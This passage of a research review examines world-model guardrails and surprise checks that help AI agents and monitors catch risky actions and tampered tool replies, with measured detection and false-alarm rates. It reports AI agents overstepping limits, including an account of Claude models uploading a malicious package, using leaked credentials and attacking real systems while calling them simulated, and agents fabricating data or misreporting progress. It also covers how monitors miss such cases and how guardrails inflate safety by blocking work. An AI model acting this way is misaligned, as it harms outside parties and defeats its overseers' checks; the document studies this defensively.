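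The models often had high accuracy but low recall, meaning they identified only a small share of the risky actions. Accuracy can mislead because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 were risky, a model that called every action safe would be 95% accurate and miss every risk. Models also often failed to identify which policy an action would violate. This matters for SafePred because its score and advice depend on the violated policies.

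Several models' recall dropped sharply after the first action, even where their accuracy held steady. But Qwen-AgentWorld, the world model trained to imitate seven environments, had fairly stable recall when it judged a later action directly. Giving the models the task's full policies often helped, but asking them to predict each intermediate step did not consistently help.

The later predictions are hard because the correct answer depends on what the agent in the recording went on to do, so the model has to predict the agent's choices as well as the environment's responses. This difficulty has little to do with safety. A guardrail can check again before each action, so it doesn't need to make all its predictions that far ahead. But it does need to predict harm early when the first step towards it is irreversible, as with the Python upgrade.

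### Why a false forecast can produce a high safety score

In the most revealing experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept enforcement in place but altered the world model's output. In one condition, they removed the advice and replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. The software still used the original judgement of whether the action was risky. In another, they reversed that judgement, so the software blocked actions the world model had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky. In a third, they replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in an isolated copy of the environment.

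These are the digital-workflow results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| What the guardrail used | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original judgement with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed judgement and advice | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When unrelated text replaced the real explanation, the agent was at least as safe but completed less of its work. The blocking seems to have kept this agent safe, while the explanation helped it find an acceptable way to finish the task. The forecast may still have contributed to safety, since the blocking relied on the original risk judgement.

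The reversed forecast had the highest safety score, although it was wrong by design. This is probably because most proposed actions were safe, so reversing the judgement blocked most of them and left the agent few chances to break a rule. With the reversed forecast, Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7.

A guardrail can score well on safety by stopping agents from completing tasks, even if it doesn't identify risks correctly. Ruling this out requires at least a completion rate on harmless tasks. SafePred passes this test because its agents completed more tasks than unprotected ones. VANGUARD passes it on AgentDojo but reports only attack success on the other three benchmarks, including the one with the largest improvement. Those three results don't show whether VANGUARD predicted consequences accurately or was just too cautious.

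Completion rates don't show whether the forecasts themselves were useful. Testing that requires a control that either blocks the same share of actions at random or, as Zhao and colleagues did, keeps the blocking but replaces the explanation. None of the other guardrail papers discussed here reports such a control.

The effect of the explanation also varied between models. Unrelated text raised safety and lowered completion for GLM, much as it did for Qwen, but lowered both for Gemini. Real results from an isolated copy raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen and GLM scored slightly lower with them than with normal forecasts. Even a correct prediction of the next step prevents only violations visible in that step.

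### Agents seldom ask for a forecast

Advisory prediction can help only if the agent asks for it at the right moment. In Zhao and colleagues' digital workflows, agents consulted the world model in 25 to 47% of runs. In household tasks, three of the four models consulted it in 7% of runs or fewer. Agents usually changed their next digital action after a consultation, but the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections never exceeded 20%.

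Agents sometimes stopped checking because a forecast was favourable. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The world model predicted zero risk. The agent took this as confirmation that nothing was wrong and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule, which SafePred's policies or a surprise check might have caught.

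Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found the same reluctance in older models. They gave nine models two puzzle games, a navigation task and a robot-arm task. Each model could try an action in a simulator before taking it for real. The simulator copied the environment exactly, so its predictions were correct and any failure came from how the agent used them.

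Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in 99.6% of cases, GPT-5 in 20.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 6.6%. Six of the nine models did worse on average when it was available, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved, by one and two percentage points respectively. Llama 4 Maverick, which used it most, dropped from 35% to 27%. On questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it and most other models rarely did.

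Requiring a simulation before each action made performance even worse. Agents often repeated simulations without making progress, misread the results, or used them to confirm a wrong idea. Success also fell as the number of simulations rose, but agents may have run more of them on harder tasks. Qian and colleagues suggest using the simulator to compare several possible actions instead of confirming one. They also recommend training agents to use it, since instructions and examples in the prompt weren't enough.

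These results favour guardrails that run automatically over forecasts that an agent can request. They also suggest that VANGUARD benefits from its forecasts, when many agents don't, partly because its training rewards using them well.

### Checking the forecast against what happened

None of the five guardrails compares its forecast with the real result while the agent is working. SafePred starts again from the new screen at the next step. SeerGuard captures the next screenshot but doesn't check it against the description it just wrote. SafeMCP adds the real state to the history. VANGUARD compares forecasts with real continuations only in training. Qian and colleagues propose a component that would check whether results match expectations, but they haven't built it.

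Adding the comparison could take little extra work, because the forecast already exists. SafePred lists the screen elements it predicts will appear and disappear, and ordinary software could check many of them against the next screen. SafeMCP trains a model to minimise the surprisal of the real next state, and that model could calculate the same value during a run, once the result arrived. In the refund example, a guardrail that predicted a confirmation for $38 could raise an alarm if the confirmation showed $380. The money would already have gone, but the alarm could stop the assistant from issuing another refund through the same faulty tool.

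DreamGuard has almost everything it needs for a surprise score. Before an observation arrives, it has a predicted distribution $p(z \mid m)$ over its summary $z$ of the new state, where $m$ is its memory of the run. Once it reads the observation $o$, it has an updated distribution $q(z \mid m, o)$. Its training already measures the distance between the two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid m, o) \,\|\, p(z \mid m)\big)$$

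A large value would mean the observation was unexpected. However, Lin and colleagues train for summaries that are predictable and leave out arbitrary details. This helps the guardrail judge risk, but a summary may omit the altered price or account number that a surprise check needs.

An operator could also use the comparison to decide when to stop trusting the guardrail. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household runs, enforced prediction blocked an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off first. The simulator then returned an error saying that the strip could not be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the software allowed the action, which failed the safety check. The error message showed that the precaution had failed, but the system did not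 make the next decision stricter in response. A rule requiring a person's approval after a failed precaution would have stopped the second attempt.

Such a record would have a systematic gap, because a blocked action has no real result. If the world model wrongly predicts that a refund will break a rule, the guardrail blocks the refund and the record doesn't show the error. The record would contain evidence about risks the guardrail missed, but almost none about harmless actions it stopped. Where an isolated copy of the environment exists, running some blocked actions there would fill part of this gap. Long-term forecasts are also hard to check, since an operator may not learn for weeks whether a deleted log was needed for an audit. Those outcomes can help recalibrate the guardrail later, but only short-term forecasts can be checked in time to affect the agent's next step.

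## Do agents notice on their own when feedback contradicts their expectations?

Agents sometimes notice, but not reliably enough to replace a separate monitor. In several experiments, agents read text that should have changed their plans but carried on as before. In others, they recognised the problem and then explained it away. Many of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, but models released in 2026 have made similar mistakes.

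### Solutions left in plain sight

An agent that pays attention to its surroundings should react if it comes across the answer to its task. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting complete, correct solutions in three existing benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software projects) and AppWorld (tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email and calendars). In the first two, the researchers put a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

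A solution counted as found when it appeared in the output of one of the agent's commands. It counted as used if the agent mentioned it in any command, even one that only read it. The ranges in the table cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on terminal tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs that found the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
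| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The Terminal-Bench results are striking because the prompt already included an instruction to investigate every file the agents found. With a plainer prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often with more reasoning, in 11%, 28% and 37% of runs at the low, medium and high settings. Part of the increase came from finding the file more often, but among runs that found it, the share that used it also rose, from 18% to 46%. In AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting.

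Extra tools, by contrast, reduced use of the planted solution. On SWE-bench, agents used it less often with a command line and a dedicated file editor than with a command line alone, in all four combinations of model and agent software. In one combination, gpt-oss-120b's rate of using the solution fell from 16.0% to 8.4%. Yet on the original benchmark, without planted solutions, the editor raised that agent's completion rate from 5.8% to 50.8%. The paper's abstract links curiosity with better performance on ordinary tasks. That link held when the prompts changed, but not when the editor was added.

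The effect of training is less clear. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning either on AppWorld tasks or on a broader set of terminal tasks. In AppWorld, the version trained only on AppWorld completed more tasks at the first attempt (44.2% versus 34.5%) but used the solution less often (3.7% versus 6.3%). On Terminal-Bench, it also used the solution less often, because it found the file less often. Both versions used the solution about 63% of the time once they had found it. Three attempts to train agents to react to unexpected information all failed, including one that removed files during a run and later restored them.

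### Did the agents miss the shortcut or decline it?

An agent might notice a file called `solution.sh` but choose not to use it, because that would be cheating or because the file looks like a trap. To test this, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote in the three steps after finding a solution they never used. In 50.0% of these runs by gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in its reasoning. In another 44.6%, it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. It said it preferred its own approach in 4.9% of runs, and it never said it suspected a trap. On SWE-bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of such runs by either model.

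The file's name made little difference either. Agents opened a planted `README.md` about as often as a planted `solution.sh` (37.5% versus 37.1%), although `README.md` looks much less like a leaked answer.

This evidence makes deliberate refusal unlikely as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some agents that mentioned the file and moved on may have had reasons they didn't write down. The planted text was also useful and true, whereas a surprise check is meant to catch feedback that is wrong or out of place, so an agent could overlook a shortcut and still notice a refund for the wrong amount.

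When the solution first appeared, the researchers inserted a message asking the agent whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. This reminder raised use of the solution from 37% to 53% and task completion from 56% to 60%. The researchers knew exactly when to send it. In ordinary use, a surprise check could trigger the reminder, although the warnings Panthi and Abdelfattah sent after faulty results had little effect without a list of other tools.

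### When an action has no effect

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a more direct contradiction in *MIRAGE-Bench*, in which an agent acts and the page stays the same. They found steps in a simulated software company where an agent switched from one colleague's chat to another's. They then replaced the page after the switch with a copy of the page before it. Each model read the history and proposed its next action.

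Missing a contradiction can have serious consequences. In one case, an agent had to tell several colleagues that their passwords were invalid. It tried to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's, but the page still showed Mike's. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

Across all test cases of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded as if the action had worked, or made a comparable error, 20.5% of the time. The rate was 38.5% for GPT-4o and 56.4% for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The published scores imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet explicitly recognised the failure in only about 58% of cases. These rates are approximate, because the judge model agreed with human graders on about 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark.

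Some agents noticed the problem and still responded badly. One couldn't reach a colleague to ask about salaries, so it made up the salaries in the project plan. Ordinary code can check whether a page changed after a click that should have changed it, so a monitor could detect this kind of fault without a world model.

### Contradictions in longer runs

In a longer run, the contradiction may appear many steps after the original error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

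One agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two earlier observations contained evidence of the mistake.

Newer models can also miss problems like this. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, added or falsified information in users' requests, written procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions. They then examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed the altered version of a task it had completed in its original form. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its input.

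Both studies examined only failures, so they leave out runs in which an agent noticed a contradiction and recovered. In the second study, some models' performance fell much less than others'. On a set of professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 after the changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

Some recent models also notice when a tool they need is missing. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions for a disaster-relief task required a verification tool that the researchers had removed. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the missing tool and gave the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that it was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. But a missing tool is easier to notice than a false result, since the agent can compare its instructions with its list of tools. Failing to notice false results can hurt performance. *Don't Blindly Trust It*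 (2026) reports that agents receiving persistently misleading feedback can do worse than the same agents with no feedback.

### Corrupted readings on a power grid

A second language model that explains the agent's behaviour may not be a good monitor. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built a statistical agent that tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. At each step, a language model wrote one sentence explaining the agent's action to a human operator.

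For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to every demand reading. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each wrote ten explanations during this period, and none of the 30 flagged the readings as suspicious. At the last step, GPT-4o noted that demand was above the forecast, by 480 megawatts on its figures, and called the agent's action "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

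GPT-4o therefore had both a prediction and a conflicting observation, but treated the difference as normal. That may have been reasonable, since the agent's usual error was about 403 megawatts, which put the false readings only slightly outside its normal range. The prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications and "not the math", and it showed them one step at a time. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error and didn't compare the models with a simple statistical detector. A cumulative-sum test would be a natural comparison, because the readings were wrong in the same direction ten times in a row.

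### Models that explained away signs of a real network

An agent's existing beliefs can distort how it interprets new evidence. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

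In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it treated them as part of the exercise.

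Anthropic later showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller in another incident, where an internal research model interpreted 31% of the evidence as real while investigating the question, and separate copies shown each piece alone interpreted 66% as real.

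Asking the question may explain part of the gap, since it made the copies consider whether the system was real, which Mythos 5 mostly did not do. A model that called every output real would also have done well on this test, so measuring accuracy fairly would require including outputs from a simulated network.

Recognising the evidence often didn't change what the models did. Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and added signs that the network was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it continued with harmful actions in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that a host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route in every replay, and the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of them. In a third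 incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. In its tests, newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30% of simulated replications of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

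These incidents concern the models' beliefs about their surroundings and did not test a surprise check. No world model predicted the tool outputs, and the false information came from the prompt, not the tools. The case still suggests that a monitor should judge events without relying on the agent's interpretation. Anthropic found that a new set of monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

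### EvoBelief: writing the prediction down first

It is harder to explain away a result after committing to a prediction. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, use this principle to help agents learn how an environment works. Before each action, a language model predicts the outcome, and EvoBelief then compares that prediction with what happens. A mismatch can lead to a hypothesis of the form

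$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y$$

which means that if condition $C$ holds, action $A$ will produce the observable result $Y$. In a household game, for example, the agent may hypothesise that cooling an object works only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge.

The language model can help compare the prediction with the result, but program code decides whether the result counts as evidence. A mismatch must appear in the environment's reply, not just in the agent's summary of it. The code ignores errors caused by the interface, such as a badly formed command. It also sets the criteria for an experiment before it runs. The result can then support the hypothesis, contradict it or be inconclusive.

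The event that suggested a hypothesis never counts as evidence for it. In most of the environments, a hypothesis needs support from at least two objects in two separate episodes before it can guide the agent. At least one of those results must come from a decision that the hypothesis did not influence. Later contradictions can narrow, suspend or retire the resulting rule.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld (the household game) and ScienceWorld (a simulated laboratory). None of these agents could look up records of earlier episodes when choosing an action.

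| Method | ALFWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 | ScienceWorld, Haiku 4.5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 33.6 | 46.3 | 55.6 | 41.1 |
| Predictions without learned rules | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| WorldEvolver | 35.1 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| EvoBelief | 66.4 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 71.1 |

Prediction alone had no consistent benefit, raising the completion rate in two columns and lowering it in the other two. For example, an agent that made predictions but couldn't learn from them tried to cool a mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge. It predicted that the mug would cool, but the game returned "Nothing happens," and the agent never recovered before running out of steps. EvoBelief had already learned from other objects that it had to be at the fridge to cool something, so it walked there first and finished the task in ten decisions. When agents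 could look up earlier episodes, EvoBelief's lead over WorldEvolver in ALFWorld with GPT-5.4 shrank from 14 points to less than 5.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether EvoBelief would notice a hidden change. In a grid game, the key that opened a door changed after 20 episodes. In one version of the game, on layouts used during the system's development, EvoBelief completed 78% of episodes before the change and 82% after it, while the agent without learned rules completed almost none. On new layouts across two versions, EvoBelief completed 69.6% of episodes and the agent without learned rules completed 1.3%. In a simulated reactor laboratory, EvoBelief inferred a hidden numerical law and completed 10 of 12 standard tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones. None of the other methods completed any.

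These results show that agents can make better use of contradictory feedback when software keeps track of the evidence. They don't include a detection rate or any tests with tampered feedback. A tool that consistently returned the same false result could lead EvoBelief to accept a false rule, a risk that GLOVE shares. EvoBelief also needs two to about eight model calls per decision, and its experiments would be unsuitable for actions such as refunds.

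A monitor could use the written prediction without the experiments. If the shop's assistant recorded the refund it expected before calling `issue_refund`, it couldn't later treat a wrong amount as the one it had expected. This only works if the prediction is right. If the assistant had misread the order and predicted a refund of $380 instead of $38, a confirmation for $380 would match and raise no alarm.

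## Why do harmless runs raise alarms while some tampering stays hidden?

A surprise check measures how unusual a reply is, not whether it is true. It can miss a false reply that looks ordinary and flag a harmless one, since tools often return unusual replies without any tampering. Agents also make many calls, and attacks are probably rare, so even a check that rarely misjudges a call can raise hundreds of false alarms for each real one. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more tampering through.

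### Honest tools change their answers

Some tools can return different results for identical calls. *ProbeID* (2026), a study of whether MCP tools keep behaving the same way, sent repeated identical calls to 59 real tools. Sixteen gave varying replies, even after software put them into a standard form. A day later, four tools had changed by more than their usual variation. Three of these belonged to a weather server, whose replies should change, so a monitor that expected the previous day's forecast would raise a false alarm every day.

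Updates and reinstallations cause mismatches too. When the researchers reinstalled four of the servers at the same recorded version numbers, three more tools behaved differently. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes an update with security consequences. When an agent gives only a name for a new code repository, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. An agent that expected a private repository but reached the older version would publish its user's code. An alarm would be useful here even though no attacker is involved, so some alarms that follow updates are worth investigating.

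Changes in live data can hide faults as well as cause false alarms. Dip and colleagues test whether a service has ignored a filter by changing the filter's value and counting the results again. If the count stays the same, the service probably ignored the filter. On a live service, four wrong answers passed this test because the total had changed slightly between the two queries.

Rare but honest cases also raise alarms. A shop's records may contain only positive prices until someone orders a kettle with a free gift, which could break a rule that prices are always positive. For a rule that has held in all $n$ clean examples, Dip and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as $1/(n+2)$. The estimated rate is 17% for a rule based on four examples, and it takes 98 examples to reach 1%. Many of the outcome contracts described earlier need only two to four examples.

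### What more knowledge would fix

Some of the predictor's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge, such as not knowing that a field has been renamed. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more examples or better documentation would remove it. The rest, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from randomness in the environment, such as a new tracking number, and no amount of training will reduce it.

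A designer can estimate how much of each there is by training several world models on different samples of clean runs. If $P_k$ is the distribution predicted by model $k$ and $\bar{P}$ is the average of all $K$ distributions, then

$$H(\bar{P}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(P_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_k \,\|\, \bar{P}\big)$$

The first term on the right is the average randomness in the models' predictions, and the second is the disagreement between them. Suppose two models predict whether an order is "shipped" or "delivered". If both give the two outcomes equal probability, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it in the first term. If one gives "shipped" a probability of 1 and the other gives "delivered" a probability of 1, the total is again 0.69 nats, but all of it is disagreement, which more data should reduce. The method fails when all the models share a gap in what they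 have learned and make the same wrong prediction.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) describes a false alarm caused by limited training. An agent learned to cross a small grid from left to right, through a door, so it had little reason to look at the back of the door. When it later saw the back, its world model treated this normal view as a change in the environment. In a test where only a fake goal should have counted as a change, detection accuracy was 49%. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised accuracy to 91%.

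Subtracting the entropy from the surprisal corrects only for randomness that the model expects. It doesn't help when the model is confident because it has never seen an exception.

### One real alarm in 300

The outcome contracts of Panthi and Abdelfattah flagged 1.39% of correct tool results and 79.6% of silent faults. To convert these figures into rates per run, suppose that every run has 20 calls and that false alarms on different calls are independent. The probability that a clean run raises at least one alarm is

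$$1 - (1 - 0.0139)^{20} \approx 0.244$$

Suppose also that one run in 1,000 contains a single tampered reply, and that the contracts catch tampering as often as they caught accidental faults. The second assumption is optimistic, because an attacker who knows the rules can tamper without breaking them.

In 100,000 runs, 100 would contain tampering, and the monitor would catch about 80 of them. About 24,400 of the 99,900 clean runs would also raise an alarm, so about one alarm in 300 would be real. If a person needed one minute to review each alarm, finding each real case would take about five hours.

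In general, if $\pi$ is the share of runs with tampering, $d$ the detection rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate per call and $n$ the number of calls,

$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\big[1-(1-f)^n\big]}$$

False alarms would have to fall to about one in 25,000 calls, roughly 1/350 of the measured rate, for half of all alarms to be real at the same detection rate.

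The independence assumption probably overstates how many runs are affected. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's recordings from 427 public tools, most of the 0.80% of replies that were flagged came from 54 tools. If flags were independent, about 15% of 20-call runs would raise an alarm. If all the flags came evenly from those 54 tools, every tool received the same number of calls, and each run used only one tool, the figure would be about 9%. The operator can also use this clustering to decide which rules to repair first.

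Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report the same problem with a monitor that compares an agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. With a threshold that flagged 10% of good runs, 25% of alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% failed. Both figures imply that the monitor caught about 63% of failed runs. At that detection rate, if one run in 1,000 failed, about one alarm in 160 would be real. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people review first, not to replace their review.

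### What a second check costs

A second check can remove many false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A persistence rule, which raises an alarm only if the surprise recurs, can do better still against tampering that lasts. The table shows both methods applied to the 100,000 runs above, assuming the second check confirms 5% of the first check's false alarms and 80% of its correct ones. The first two rows and the last assume one tampered reply per affected run, and the third assumes two consecutive ones, each caught independently.

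| Rule for an alarm | Clean runs flagged | Tampered runs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surprising reply | 24.4% | 79.6% | 1 in 300 |
| One surprising reply, confirmed by a second check | 1.4% | 63.7% | 1 in 23 |
| Two surprising replies in a row, lasting tampering | 0.36% | 63.4% | 1 in 7 |
| Two surprising replies in a row, one-off tampering | 0.36% | 2.2% | 1 in 166 |

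The persistence rule misses almost all one-off tampering, because it catches a single tampered reply only if a false alarm happens to occur next to it. Yet a planted delivery note or a false refund amount can do damage in a single reply. For lasting tampering, the true detection rate may be higher than the table shows, since a false value that breaks a rule once will usually break it again.

However, Dip and colleagues found that a learned rule that raised a false alarm about a reply tended to raise it again when the harness repeated the call. A shop that has renamed a field will return the new name every time. The second check therefore needs different evidence.

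Dip and colleagues check counts with arithmetic. For example, the number of delivered orders plus the number of undelivered ones should equal the total, so the harness queries all three. On 49 correct answers from public services, this check raised no false alarms. In runs with faults it was designed to catch, withholding any count that failed twice reduced wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% across seven models. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly reported that they couldn't determine the count. On six fault types written after the researchers had fixed the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

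Repeating a call without checking anything works well for brief glitches. On tasks with a one-time fault, agents that received only the second reply to each call completed 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for Dip and colleagues' own system. When the fault persisted, repetition left 74.4% of answers wrong, about the same as no protection. It also duplicated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, so it is suitable only for calls that read data. Even then, the harness should hold back the first reply until the second arrives. Otherwise, the agent may read an attacker's text in the first reply before an untampered second reply leads the harness to dismiss the first as a harmless glitch.

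### Sudden changes in games and robots

Most direct tests of the surprise check come from simulated robots and video games, where a learned world model predicts each observation. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) trained agents with DreamerV3, an algorithm that jointly learns a world model and a way of acting. At each step, the world model predicted the next 16 observations. They measured error as the average absolute difference between these predictions and the actual observations.

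In one task, a simulated figure walked normally for 500 steps before the researchers increased gravity by 50%. The figure then fell repeatedly, and each fall raised the error. In another task, a robot arm picked up a ball and held it in place. The error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was fetching the ball, then dropped to about 0.4. When the researchers tripled the gear ratio in the elbow, the error rose to about 1.0. A threshold low enough to catch this fault would also have flagged the normal pick-up. The fault was much clearer in the elbow's speed alone, just as the kettle's changed price stands out more when the monitor scores it separately.

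Domberg and Schildbach also flew a real 600-gram drone around a one-metre square and hit it with a broomstick. The prediction error peaked clearly, although normal flight was noisier than in simulation. One permanent mismatch was unrelated to the blow, probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The experiments illustrate single runs and don't provide detection rates. Some other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the overall error, and the researchers caution that the size of the error does not measure danger.

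The novelty-detection experiments by Zollicoffer and colleagues do provide error rates. Their detector has no threshold to tune. It raises an alarm when the following inequality fails:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{h,x} \,\|\, p_h) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{h,x} \,\|\, p_0) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{h,x} \,\|\, p_x)$$

Each $p$ is the model's estimate of the current state, and its subscript shows whether the model could use the history $h$, the current image $x$, both or neither. The left side is the surprise the image causes, and the right side measures how much the image helps when the model has no history. In unchanged environments, the false-alarm rate was at most 1%. An older detector based on a cumulative-sum test had rates of 17 to 43% on four Atari games.

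Detection depended heavily on what was changed. The detector flagged invisible cars in the game Freeway almost immediately, but took an average of 53 steps to flag a boxer fighting with one arm. When the researchers changed the damping in a four-legged robot's movements, detection took 90 to 113 steps, and the detector's scores distinguished changed from normal conditions barely better than chance (0.51). A low false-alarm rate therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, even with the same world model.

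### Choosing the least surprising sensor

A system can also use surprise to decide which inputs to trust. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated driving and navigation by corrupting sensors with glare, random noise, delays and other faults. When a sensor was unusually surprising, the system looked for the combination of sensors that best matched the world model's prediction and ignored the others. Its training had included randomly missing sensors.

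In the driving tasks, up to five sensors failed at once, and the system generally kept a higher driving score than the alternatives. At least one sensor always worked, though, so the system never had to drive with only false information.

With a single sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues rejected any image whose reconstruction error was at least five standard deviations from the normal average, and used the model's prediction until a usable image arrived. They applied a similar method to Cosmos, a model that generates video, after corrupting 75% of the input frames. The average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810 (about 7%). These experiments measured performance rather than the share of faults caught.

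Unlike a faulty camera, an attacker can choose which errors to introduce. If the kettle shop's assistant trusted whichever source was least surprising, it would trust a forged record that matched its expectations over an accurate one showing that the parcel had been lost.

### Drift that stays below the threshold

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied false readings that develop gradually. Four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) moved normally for 300 steps. For the remaining 700, Hong added a growing error to their speed readings, $\varepsilon t$ after $t$ steps, and varied the drift rate $\varepsilon$ from 0.0001 to 0.5. Hong ran 80 episodes for each combination of robot, detector and drift rate.

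A small network predicted the next reading from the current one and the robot's action. Three kinds of detector monitored its errors. The first smoothed the errors and raised an alarm when they stayed more than $z$ standard deviations above normal for $W$ steps. The second flagged unusual variation in the errors, and the third flagged individual errors above a high percentile.

In each case, detection rose sharply from almost zero to almost 100% once the drift rate passed a threshold $\varepsilon^*$. For the first kind of detector, the threshold roughly followed

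$$\varepsilon^* \propto z^{\alpha} W^{\beta}$$

The exponents varied between robots, so doubling $z$ raised the threshold by about 35% for HalfCheetah but by about 155% for Ant, whose normal errors included more extreme values. The formula explained 78 to 97% of the variation for individual robots, but a single formula for all four explained only 45%. The threshold depended on the normal noise, the detector's settings, and how strongly the drift affected prediction errors in that environment.

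Better predictions didn't necessarily improve detection. Hopper had the smallest prediction errors of the four robots but the highest detection threshold (0.007 to 0.012). Enlarging HalfCheetah's network reduced its average squared error from 0.254 to 0.145 without noticeably changing the threshold, because the detector measured errors relative to their normal variation. Similarly, a language model that scores better at imitating tools won't necessarily help a monitor catch smaller changes.

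Hopper also fell before the detector could gather enough evidence. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell after an average of 25 steps, but the detector needed about 50, so no detector fired. Hopper was already unstable and fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift, but the drift made it fall sooner.

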